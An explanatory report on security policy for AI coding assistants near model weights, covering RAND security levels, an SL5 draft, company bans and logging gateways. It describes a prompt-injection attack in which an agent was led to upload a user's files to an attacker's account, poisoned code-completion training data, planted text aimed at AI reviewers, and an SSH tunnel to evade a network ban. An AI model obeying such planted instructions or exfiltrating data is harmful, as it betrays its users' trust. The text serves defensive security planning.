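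In February 2026, Anthropic listed egress controls first among ten notable measures for protecting weights. The company said only that they make a large theft slower and easier to detect. Anthropic listed them again in its August 2026 risk report but blacked out caveats on six of the ten measures, and rud.is notes that readers cannot tell which six. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the egress bandwidth limits have exceptions, or whether traffic from coding assistants is exempt.

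Anthropic has not given a figure for the limit in any of these accounts. The allowlist in OpenAI's 2024 outline controls where data can go but doesn't cap how much can leave, so a cluster whose allowlist includes an assistant's provider also needs a bandwidth limit.

Anthropic's stated aims also leave out the people most likely to use an assistant near the weights. The ASL-3 standard is meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as anyone who has continuing access to those systems or can request temporary access. A researcher who fine-tunes an unreleased model fits that definition, even if they are honest. Anthropic's published case for its controls therefore does not include a promise that they would stop such a person from sending the weights out.

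## What do published security standards say about assistants near weights?

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves which attackers to defend against. Three published documents, all voluntary, offer a common basis for comparison. RAND's 2024 study covers weights. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended its approach to algorithmic insights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the highest level of protection.

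Only the July 2026 study has an explicit rule about coding assistants. The rule bars developers who work with sensitive insights from using other companies' cloud assistants, but it applies only at the fourth and fifth of five security levels. An organisation can aim for the fourth level for its weights without adopting the rule.

### Five kinds of attacker, five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their people, time and money, and defines a security level for each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

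| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money and skill but more access) |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, plus state resources |
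| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus expertise years ahead of public knowledge |

RAND expects SL4 to stop most standard state operations, but says only that a system at SL5, the highest level, "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones. In 2024 it thought no organisation could reach SL5 yet, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

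SL3 is the first level to address insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks to an organisation that has only reached SL2. Defences against insiders also help against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account, so SL3 is the first level that deals seriously with the kind of access a coding agent has.

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The experts estimated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then added a defence against each method at the lowest level where the method scored above 1 for that level's attackers.

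### What the 2024 study requires where researchers use weights

The requirements for research environments apply to work on large trained models, such as fine-tuning, but not to research on smaller models. They would therefore apply to the failed fine-tuning job described earlier.

The chapters in which RAND defines its levels don't mention coding assistants, and none of the 38 methods of theft refers to one. The nearest is prompt-triggered code execution, in which an attacker writes a prompt that makes a model run code it should not. The gap is not surprising, since the study came out before Claude Code or the Codex command-line tool. Several of its measures would restrict an assistant anyway:

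- At SL2, weights stay on servers and never on laptops, and the organisation logs all sensitive interactions.
- At SL3, staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying harder. Any code that touches the weights must offer only simple forms of access and contain as little outside code as possible.
- At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave, all external interfaces use specialised hardware, and a strict allowlist controls which applications can run.
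- At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use.

RAND does not say what this means for assistants, but some of it is easy to infer. An agent on a login node would conflict with SL3 if it could read the checkpoint directory. Its client is a large piece of outside code that changes often and can run almost any command its user can, so it is far from a "simple" form of access. A researcher could still use an external assistant on a machine that has the training code but can reach the weights only through the approved interface. At SL5, no external assistant could work on the isolated network.

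Some of the experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. If the number fell that far, most researchers and their AI assistants would work outside the environment that holds the weights.

### Separate levels for algorithmic insights

The 2024 study left the protection of source code and architecture to others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed it at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts participated, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time, and the researchers held longer interviews with eight experts. Participants rated which attackers could carry out each method of theft and how well defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong, and collected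 more comments on a draft before publishing the study on 20 July 2026.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of stealing insights, six of them new, and count the other 38 as carried over from the 2024 study. One of the 38 is leakage through code assistants, although the 2024 list has no such entry. The entry mainly concerns assistants that can read a company's whole codebase and may show restricted code to employees who shouldn't see it. The risk that an assistant's provider learns something from a prompt fits better under another entry, vendors with access to information. They give cloud providers, GitHub and Slack as examples of such vendors but don't mention companies that sell AI assistants.

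Their main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them. They illustrate it with an invented company, where a researcher who selects training data wants to understand another team's training recipe:

- At level 1 she can open the entire recipe.
- At level 2 the other team's leader gives her a summary.
- At level 3 software enforces the division between the teams and logs the transfer of the summary.
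- At level 4 each team's data has its own encryption keys, and two people must approve the transfer.
- At level 5 the teams work in separate buildings, and she doesn't know who is on the other team.

These divisions also limit what an external assistant could disclose. An agent normally has its user's permissions, so at level 1 it could accidentally send out any team's work, while at level 3 it could send only the work of the user's own group and any summaries that group had received.

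### The rules on AI tools, level by level

Level 1 of the insight scale calls for "private internal test AI instances", which means that experimental models and debugging tools should stay off the public internet or behind a strong login. The phrase does not refer to a company assistant for staff, and the requirement does not restrict external assistants.

At level 2, staff may not send sensitive insights over insecure or uncontrolled channels, such as personal email and unmanaged messaging apps. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also restrict the use of highly sensitive insights to train models whose answers outsiders can see. A researcher who pasted code containing highly sensitive insights into a personal assistant account that allows training on prompts would probably break both rules. A business account whose provider promises not to train on prompts might satisfy them. Level 2 also requires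 an allowlist of browser extensions, which would cover assistants that run as extensions.

Level 3 adds technical controls. Software monitors outgoing channels for sensitive data and can block it. The operating system labels sensitive files and can restrict which programs open them and where copies go. Browsers used for sensitive work can reach only approved sites. These controls don't rule out an external assistant, but the security team would have to approve both the client and the provider. If the team then stopped the client from opening labelled files, the assistant would be of little use for the most valuable code.

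The ban starts at level 4 and, because the levels are cumulative, also applies at level 5. Its title refers to "nonlocal AI code assistants", which could cover anything that doesn't run on the developer's own machine. But the description prohibits only external cloud assistants that communicate with third-party vendors, so an assistant on the organisation's own servers seems acceptable. The ban applies only to developers who work with sensitive insights. It makes no exception for zero data retention or for requests that pass through a gateway.

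Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the ban under software integrity and supply chains, next to measures against tampered code, rather than under data protection. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that an outside assistant can introduce bad code as well as send code out. They cite research from 2021 in which attackers planted files in a code-completion model's training data, so that it suggested weak encryption in situations the attackers chose but otherwise worked normally.

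Level 4 also requires an air gap around production systems that run highly sensitive workloads, so an external assistant could not work on them even without the ban. The ban therefore matters most on the workstations where researchers write and test code.

### Weights at level 4, insights at level 2

An organisation can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Such a company would not have to ban external assistants.

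A company would find it harder to reach a higher level for its insights than for its weights, because each insight level includes the measures of the matching weight level by default. A company that fully adopted level 4 for its insights would also have adopted it for its weights. A company that says it meets "SL4" without specifying weights or insights therefore leaves open whether its researchers may send code to another company's model.

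Level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights would be an odd choice for a company worried about coding assistants. It would most strongly protect the weights, which an assistant is least likely to send, and give much weaker protection to the code and ideas in ordinary prompts. This combination makes more sense for a company whose methods are mostly public or go out of date quickly. A company might also accept losing some ideas in exchange for faster research.

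### How strong is the case for the level 4 ban?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to place little burden on organisations. The restrictions become noticeable at level 3, and at levels 4 and 5 they would probably change how the whole organisation works.

The experts argued most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration or company culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be a heavy burden, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified that burden for a particular organisation. The study doesn't report how opinion divided on the assistant ban.

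The workshop's participants probably underestimated how much developers would lose under the ban today. In May 2025, when they met, Claude Code was about three months old. Coding assistants were useful then, but at some developers they now write most of the code. The researchers gathered further comments after the workshop, but they don't say whether anyone reconsidered the ban.

The choice of participants may have had a similar effect. The study's table of expertise lists four people in security engineering, four in security leadership and only one in AI research. Security specialists are well placed to judge how an attacker might steal code, but less so to judge how much slower a research team would be without its assistant.

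The experts' ratings are also hard to check. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix contains only the guidance on compartments. Readers can't see there how feasible the experts thought leakage through code assistants was, or for which attackers.

Neither RAND study measures outcomes, and nobody has compared organisations at different levels to see which lose fewer secrets. The evidence that particular attacks work is much better, because both studies cite real thefts and demonstrations, including the GitHub Copilot Chat flaw that exposed private code. These cases show that a method is possible, but whether a ban belongs at level 4 or level 3 remains a matter of judgement.

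Both RAND and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their lists of measures rough benchmarks and warn against treating them as a complete standard. In both studies, the experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. Opinions about the higher levels in 2024 ranged from thinking SL3 would be enough against every attacker to thinking nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The ban on external assistants belongs to these contested higher levels, so a security team should treat it as informed advice about a particular threat, not as a settled minimum.

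### The SL5 draft and its zones

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that brings together security staff from AI developers, data-centre companies and government. The group aims to make it possible for developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 of the draft, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special chips. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls.

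The draft has some authority because people who run security at leading developers helped shape it. Its acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. However, the draft is not independent support for RAND's work, because it uses RAND's definition of SL5 and some of the same people contributed to both documents. The acknowledgments in both include Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud.

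Thiergart and colleagues divide a developer's systems into zones. The largest is the SL5 Network, which the developer uses to build, train and internally run its protected models. An air gap separates it from all outside networks. The network can connect several sites over encrypted lines, but staff can use it only from physically hardened rooms where wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed.

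The SL5 Network contains weight enclaves, which hold the protected models and the machines that need direct access to them for training, fine-tuning or answering requests. Only cryptographically signed code that has passed testing can run in an enclave. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it, although the authors have not yet set the limit. They describe the enclaves as air-gapped but allow code and API traffic to cross the boundary, so an enclave is better understood as a tightly controlled part of the network than as a fully disconnected one.

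The draft also protects research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models. A developer therefore has less room under the draft than under RAND's two scales to protect its weights more strictly than its ideas.

### Where each kind of assistant could run under the draft

The draft never mentions coding assistants, but three passages are relevant to them. It prohibits "interactive coding environments" in the weight enclaves. It warns that attackers may hide text in code to mislead AI systems that review it. It expects AI models to write and run research experiments, which must take place outside the enclaves in confined environments with few privileges.

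Thiergart and colleagues had this last use in mind, and they give a developer that is close to automating AI research as a main reason for building an SL5 system. They would let researchers use AI tools, as long as the tools and everything they read stay inside the air gap. The table shows what their rules would probably mean for each kind of assistant. The entries are inferences, not statements from the draft.

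| Assistant | Inside a weight enclave | Elsewhere on the SL5 Network |
|---|---|---|
| External assistant of any kind | No, it cannot reach its provider | No, for the same reason |
| Internal completion or chat tool | The model can run here, but staff cannot write code here | Yes |
| Internal coding agent | No, it would need to run new, unsigned code | Yes, if the code it writes runs in a confined environment |

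A developer could still use an external assistant on ordinary office computers with no connection to the SL5 Network. The assistant would have access only to code that the developer had decided not to protect at this level.

Suppose the researcher's fine-tuning job failed on such a system. The job needs the weights, so it would have run in an enclave. The researcher would go to a hardened room, get the log through the enclave's limited outbound connection, and give it to an internal agent elsewhere on the SL5 Network. The agent could find the fault and write a fix, but the new code would need testing and a signature before the job could run again. The agent probably could not try one setting after another on live jobs, as Claude did at Anthropic, so the repair might take much longer.

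The choice of model for the agent also affects how much traffic crosses the boundary. A less capable model could run outside the enclaves, where its answers would not count toward the cap. The developer's best model would have to stay in an enclave and send its answers out to the researcher. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or sending out only a high-level plan for weaker models to carry out.

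An air gap would keep the researcher's prompts away from competitors, but attackers could still get text in through the outside code and data that researchers need, any of which may contain instructions meant for an AI model. The draft proposes holding all such material in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people checking what the software flags. According to the draft, no current method reliably catches text planted by a sophisticated attacker, and it is unclear whether one ever will.

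## What does a ban on external assistants achieve, and what does it cost?

Under a ban, the network blocks the connection to the provider, so the agent that the researcher starts on the login node fails at its first request and can't send code or logs from the failed job to another company. The researcher still has to fix the job, and can read the log unaided, copy part of it to a machine where the company permits assistants, or look for a way around the block.

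A ban that covers only the weight-holding environment is easier to enforce than a company-wide ban and has fewer drawbacks. It also protects less, because researchers often keep copies of the training code on other machines. Most publicly known bans are based on other criteria, such as the tool, the account, the user's job or the sensitivity of the code.

### Where an organisation can draw the line

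News coverage of actual bans gives little detail on enforcement, so the table lists the usual methods.

| What the ban covers | How an organisation can enforce it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Named tools | Block the programs on company computers and the providers' addresses on the company network | New tools, and permitted tools that use the same models |
| Personal accounts | Check logins at a proxy, or lock the client's settings | Private laptops and phones |
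| Sensitive code and documents | Label the files, and let only approved programs open them | Files with the wrong label, and copies |
| Staff outside certain jobs | Give licences only to the permitted group | Colleagues who run requests for each other |
| A network zone | Deny outbound connections at the firewall | Material that people copy out of the zone |

A ban on personal accounts is hard to enforce on the network, because personal and business accounts at the same provider may connect to the same addresses, and a firewall that checks only the destination can't distinguish them. To enforce the ban, the organisation needs a proxy that decrypts the traffic, or control over the computer itself.

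Bans that cover only certain classes of code have a similar weakness. An agent normally works under its user's account, so the server that stores the code receives the same authorised request whether the person or the agent opens a file. The ban therefore has to be enforced on the user's machine, where software can distinguish an approved editor from an unapproved client, and it depends on correct file labels.

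A security team can enforce a zone ban without having to recognise the tool, the account or the file. On a network that denies outbound connections by default, the team has to leave the provider off the allowlist and keep the other entries narrow. Customers can reach some companies' models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so an entry that allows a whole cloud platform may also allow its model services.

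### Samsung and ByteDance: fear of leaks

Samsung Electronics imposed the best-known early ban on 1 May 2023, in a memo to one of its biggest divisions. Bloomberg News saw the memo, and The Japan Times (2023) carried its report. In April, Samsung engineers had accidentally leaked source code by uploading it to ChatGPT. The company worried that AI providers would store such data on their servers, where it would be hard to retrieve or delete, and might disclose it to other users.

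Samsung's ban covered the company's computers, tablets, phones and internal networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Samsung bans use of AI tools like ChatGPT over security concerns*. Employees who broke it risked losing their jobs (Fortune, 2023). Many employees may have sympathised with the policy, since 65% of respondents to an internal survey that April thought AI services posed a security risk.

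Samsung meant the restriction to be temporary, but it took about three years to begin lifting it. On 12 June 2026 its Device Experience division, which makes consumer products, began to allow ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude. *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung had until then steered staff towards its in-house platform, Gauss, and now wanted them to choose whichever tool suited the work. The chip division had not yet set a date. Less than two weeks later, Samsung agreed to provide ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex to all its employees in Korea, according to *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer* (Lee, 2026). The enterprise product includes data protection and access controls, which at least partly address the worries of 2023.

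ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also trains large AI models, so its case is closer to that of a frontier developer. In May 2025 it reportedly told staff it would phase out outside coding tools such as Cursor and Windsurf because of possible leaks, and offered its own assistant, Trae, instead. In November 2026 it began to block external AI tools from all code repositories and internal documents classed as L4, even when employees used accounts they had paid for themselves. In *ByteDance reportedly tightens access to Claude and Codex*, Wu (2026) expected the phased change to affect thousands of technical staff.

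The reports all rest on an internal notice that ByteDance circulated in the last week of October. 凤凰网's *字节跳动限制员工用个人账号通过Claude、Codex等外部AI工具访问内部资料* (2026) credits the story to 大厂日爆, an outlet that publishes leaks from large technology companies. 东方财富网's *字节跳动据悉限制使用Claude、Codex等外部AI工具* (2026) carries a version from the technology publication TMTPost, and the two agree on the main points. 每经网's *字节跳动限制外部AI工具访问内部资料* (2026) cites a person familiar with the policy, who said that staff may still use personal accounts for private purposes and for work information that is already public.

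Wu takes "L4" to be a job grade, but the Chinese reports apply it to repositories and documents. Their reading fits what Hong Dingkun, ByteDance's vice president of technology, told staff about a leak of content at L3 or above, which he said would have very serious consequences. He denied that the company wanted to force its own products on employees, saying that banning the alternatives is a poor way to promote anything.

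If Hong's account is right, ByteDance considers L3 leaks very serious but has closed only L4 material to outside models. It has also exempted some work by Seed, its AI model team. Seed's code is probably among the most valuable that ByteDance owns, but its researchers may also lose the most by giving up the best assistants. The reports don't specify which uses are exempt, or whether any happen on machines with access to model weights.

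### Meta: fear of a rival's output

Meta's limits concern the output of external assistants. In June 2026, The Information's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex* described internal guidelines that strictly limited how engineers in Meta's applied AI engineering division could use Claude Code and Codex. One memo told teams to pause some tasks because the tools' output might enter Meta's training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies".

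Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation, and it cheaply transfers some of the stronger model's skill. Meta's engineers were using Claude Code and Codex while they built MetaCode, Meta's own replacement for the two products. The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) points out that Meta could therefore distil a rival's model by accident and breach the rival's terms of service. For example, an engineer might ask Claude Code for practice problems with solutions and save them in a shared repository. If a colleague later trained MetaCode on that repository, it would learn from Claude's output without anyone having decided that it should.

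Such terms are standard. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models, with narrow exceptions such as classifiers for the customer's own use. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing models, unless Anthropic approved. These clauses protect the provider, unlike a promise not to train on prompts, which protects customers.

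The wording matters for an AI developer. OpenAI's clause concerned what a customer does with the output, mainly training on it, while Anthropic's concerned what a customer builds with the service. Read literally, Anthropic's clause might cover a competitor that uses Claude to debug training code, even if no output from Claude is used for training. Anthropic seems unlikely to read it so strictly, since Meta was an established customer and planned to keep using Claude Code. Still, a developer whose main product is a competing model would be wise to have the permitted uses written into its contract.

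A network block around the weights would do little to keep an outside model's output out of Meta's training data. Engineers could use Claude Code on their laptops and add the resulting code to the shared codebase, and a training job inside the protected zone could later read it. To prevent that, Meta would need to record which files came from an outside model and leave them out of the training data.

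Legal risk may not have been Meta's only motive, since The Next Web notes that the company also wanted to spend less on outside coding tools. ByteDance has separate rules for distillation and leaks. It reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*), while its November restrictions address leaks.

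### Goldman Sachs, Amazon and other cases

In October 2026 Goldman Sachs changed an internal policy to reserve advanced coding tools for engineers, as Bloomberg first reported on 2 November. Traders and bankers lost Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools after months of using them, while the "strats", who write quantitative software for the trading desks, kept their access. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, the traders had used the tools to monitor clients' trading and to produce text and charts, and they had no internal replacement. He finds the bank's official explanation thin and suspects that the real problem is rules and training. As recently as July, Goldman's technology chief had praised employees outside engineering for building software with AI.

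Goldman's competitors face similar risks, but not all of them have adopted the same policy. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) contrasts Goldman's policy with those of BNY, MUFG and Deutsche Bank.

An earlier restriction at Goldman was based on its contract and the location of its staff, not on how sensitive the code was. By April 2026, its bankers in Hong Kong could no longer use Claude, which they had used through an internal platform. The Financial Times first reported the change. After consulting Anthropic, Goldman interpreted its contract strictly and concluded that its Hong Kong staff should not use any Anthropic product, according to The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*.

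There is less evidence from other companies that train large models. Amazon seems to have relaxed a restriction in spring 2026. Orosz (2026) wrote in *The Pulse* in May that the company "finally allows engineers to use Claude Code and Codex". Some Google DeepMind employees can reportedly use Claude Code too. None of the reported policies at Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta or ByteDance refers specifically to a research cluster or to model weights. OpenAI's default denial of outbound connections is the closest documented practice, but its published outline does not mention coding assistants.

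### What a block around the weights protects

A zone ban removes the most likely way for a researcher to send out material accidentally. If the client cannot connect, it cannot upload anything, whichever files the agent opens and even if a setting meant to stop uploads fails. Grok Build's hidden copying of repositories to xAI's storage on Google Cloud would have failed on such a network, unless the allowlist admitted Google Cloud storage in general.

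The ban also makes it practical to limit outgoing data much more tightly, for example with RAND's 1% rule, which a large department's assistants would break within hours. Without assistant traffic in the zone, unusual transfers would be easier to notice too.

The ban protects algorithmic insights less well than it protects weights. If a researcher has a copy of the training repository on a laptop outside the weight-holding environment, an external assistant on the laptop cannot reach the checkpoint or the cluster's logs, but it can read the architecture code and the data recipe. To protect these, the company needs a rule that depends on the code, such as ByteDance's, or on the person's work, such as the ban at level 4 of RAND's scale for insights.

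A determined insider can also get around a zone ban. Someone who wants to sell a training method can memorise it or photograph a screen without using an assistant.

### Lost productivity

How much a ban slows research depends on how much faster people work with an assistant, and the best-known measurement of that is out of date. In a trial that ran from February to June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, which suggests that a ban would have saved them time.

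METR (2026) published a follow-up in February with newer tools and weaker conclusions. It paid 57 developers to work on more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI this time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

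METR believes the true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI tended to be missing from the study. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

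Developers' estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR is cautious about these numbers. Its staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew from the 2025 trial how far people can misjudge the effect.

The newest controlled result comes from the pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which used a task much like the ones researchers do on a cluster. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had an AI model, so the study doesn't measure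 how much slower researchers would be without one. It is better evidence of how much time they would lose if a ban left them with an older or weaker in-house model.

The best evidence for a whole laboratory comes from Anthropic, whose researchers use the company's own models. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check these findings properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But if the estimate is roughly right, a developer that banned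 external assistants and had no good model of its own could fall behind quickly.

Evidence also suggests that faster coding only partly translates into more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted assistants and agents at different times, using records of 300 million work events. Coding productivity rose with both kinds of tool, but output rose by less. With agents, this was partly because code review took longer and led to more revisions. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar pattern. Chen and Stratton's study is observational, so other changes at the adopting firms may explain some of the effect. Review probably also slows work less on a research cluster, where much of the code is experimental and is reviewed less strictly than product code.

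If a ban covers only one zone, researchers lose only the benefit they would have got from using external assistants there. The table shows how much longer a researcher's total work would take under three assumptions about how much time an assistant saves. It assumes that the researcher now uses an assistant for everything, that the ban leaves no substitute in the zone, and that the rest of the work is unaffected. The 4% and 18% figures come from METR's follow-up. The 50% figure is hypothetical and represents someone who works twice as fast with AI.

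| Share of working time inside the zone | Assistant saves 4% | Assistant saves 18% | Assistant saves 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% longer | 2% longer | 10% longer |
| 50% | 2% longer | 11% longer | 50% longer |
| 100% | 4% longer | 22% longer | 100% longer |

A ban could double the time researchers' work takes if they do everything on the cluster. Losing even a very useful assistant would matter much less at a company where researchers write code elsewhere and enter the zone only to run jobs. The developer can reduce the loss by moving code editing, and tests that don't need the weights, to machines outside the zone.

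### Do bans drive use out of sight?

Critics of bans argue that people will use the tools anyway, on personal accounts that the company cannot monitor. Nobody has published good figures on how often researchers at AI developers do this, so the evidence is indirect.

Some of the evidence supports the critics. ByteDance announced that it would phase out outside coding tools in 2025, and by late 2026 it needed a rule against accounts that employees had bought themselves. 凤凰网 notes that some developers use personal subscriptions to write and debug code. METR's trouble recruiting developers also suggests that the temptation to use AI is strong. A growing share of developers would not do half of their work without it, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose. One participant avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. A researcher who could save that much time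 and had a deadline might well open a personal account.

The company would then be worse off than if it had allowed a business account. Consumer terms give its code less protection against being used for training or stored for a long time, and its security team would have no record of what the researcher sent.

The argument is strongest against company-wide bans. An employee with a private laptop or phone can get around such a ban in a minute, perhaps without thinking of it as a breach. The argument is weaker inside a restricted zone, where the client has no route to the provider, so an employee who forgets the rule can't accidentally send a checkpoint's directory listing to an outside company.

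A ban that covers only a restricted zone is fairly easy to evade deliberately. A researcher who connects to the login node over SSH, the usual remote-login protocol, can often add a single option that sends the node's traffic back through their laptop, so that the agent's requests go out over the laptop's internet connection. Administrators can disable this feature, and a zone ban gives little protection until they do. But honest staff are much less likely to set up such a tunnel than to install a popular editor, because they would know that the tunnel breaks the rules.

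Copying is the more likely way around the ban. If the researcher can download the log, the cluster's firewall can't stop them from pasting it into an assistant on the laptop. This exposes less than an agent on the node would, because the researcher chooses the text and sees it before sending it, and the assistant can't go on to read the configuration files or the checkpoint directory. The pasted text can still disclose an unpublished method.

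Researchers have little reason to take a log to a personal account if they can take it to an approved assistant, either through a monitored route or on the company's own hardware. A security team can also measure demand for external assistants, which companies with looser bans can't easily do. If the firewall records each refused connection, the team can count how many researchers try to start an external assistant inside the zone and ask them what they needed it for.

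## How far can a logging gateway make an external API acceptable?

A gateway, the organisation's own proxy for model requests, gives a researcher with a failed job an approved way to ask an outside model for help. The organisation can use it to choose which account receives the requests, limit how much each person sends, and remove many of the passwords and keys that end up in prompts.

Even with a gateway, the provider has to read the code to answer questions about it, so a gateway makes an external API acceptable only for material the organisation is willing to show the provider. A gateway would not satisfy the level 4 ban that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose.

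### The path of one request

Suppose the gateway runs on its own machine just outside the weight-holding environment. The cluster's allowlist contains the gateway's internal address but not the provider's. When the researcher asks the agent about the failed job, each request goes through eight steps:

1. The client sends the request to the gateway's internal address.
2. The gateway checks the researcher's personal key, which works only at the gateway.
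3. It looks up the researcher's project and the class of data the project handles, and checks whether that combination may use the requested model.
4. It scans the text for credentials and other forbidden material, and either blocks the request or removes what it finds.
5. It checks the size of the request and how much the researcher has already sent.
6. It replaces the researcher's key with the organisation's own credential for the provider.
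7. It forwards the request.
8. It logs the request and the provider's answer, and returns the answer to the client.

An administrator can fix the gateway's address for Claude Code in a managed settings file, and a developer's own settings can't override it, according to Anthropic's *Roll out an LLM gateway for your organization*. With a further setting, Anthropic's client will refuse to start a session with any other destination. These settings apply only to the managed copy of the client. USC CARC, whose clusters let agents call outside models directly, warns that users can install their own copy of Codex, so a hard boundary also needs network and credential controls. On a cluster that denies outbound connections by default, the firewall already provides the network control.

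A separate key for each researcher (step 2) lets the organisation trace requests to a person and cancel one person's access. The provider's credential (step 6) stays on the gateway, where neither the researcher nor the agent can read it. Anthropic recommends this separation for agents in general.

Step 3 is difficult because the gateway receives unlabelled text, so it can't identify which repository a piece of code came from. An organisation could issue a different key for each project and set the rules by key, but a researcher with a key for a low-sensitivity project could still paste in code from another one.

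Step 5 can enforce the per-person volume limits that make it slow to steal weights. The limits have to allow for retries, because Claude Code may retry a failed request up to ten times.

The most detailed public account of a working gateway comes from the payments company PayPal. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that serves more than 12,000 developers and handles roughly 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models. In a benchmark, it added a median delay of 4 milliseconds, and 11 milliseconds or less for 99% of requests. The benchmark covered authentication, credentials and routing but not content scanning, which is probably the slowest step. PayPal scans only where a project's data requires it, and its filters look for personal and payment data, so its experience is of little use in judging how well a gateway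 would protect research code.

PayPal's gateway rejects requests when its control service is down or a required scan can't finish. A research cluster would need the same rule, even though a gateway outage would then stop everyone's external assistant at once.

### Why the provider's hostname is not enough

If a security team allowlists the provider's hostname instead of using a gateway, it can't tell from the address whether data is going to the organisation's account, the researcher's own or an attacker's. Personal accounts are hard to ban for the same reason.

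The security firm Prompt Armor has already demonstrated an attack that uses this weakness. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, limited outbound traffic to a short list of domains that included Anthropic's own API. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how Prompt Armor got the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account through the permitted API.

Providers offer a partial remedy. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how a company's proxy can add a header, a labelled line of information, that lists the permitted organisations. Anthropic then refuses requests from accounts outside those organisations, including requests made with an API key. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to add the header. It must also overwrite any such header the client sent, as Anthropic tells its government customers. Cato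 Networks' *Managing Tenant Restrictions for SaaS Apps (Tenant Restrictions Policy)* lists a similar header for ChatGPT.

These headers suit office laptops, where people also use the providers' websites. On a cluster a gateway is simpler, because it attaches the organisation's credential itself and the cluster needs no route to the provider. NVIDIA offers the same approach for agents in a sandbox, a confined environment with few privileges. Its *What's the safest way to give an AI coding agent access* describes a design in which the agent can reach only a local address, so even a stolen key would not let it contact the provider directly.

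If an administrator sets the gateway's address but issues no gateway key, Claude Code keeps using the researcher's saved personal login. If the gateway forwards that login, it sends the code under a personal subscription, which has weaker consumer terms. The gateway should therefore reject any request that lacks one of its own keys.

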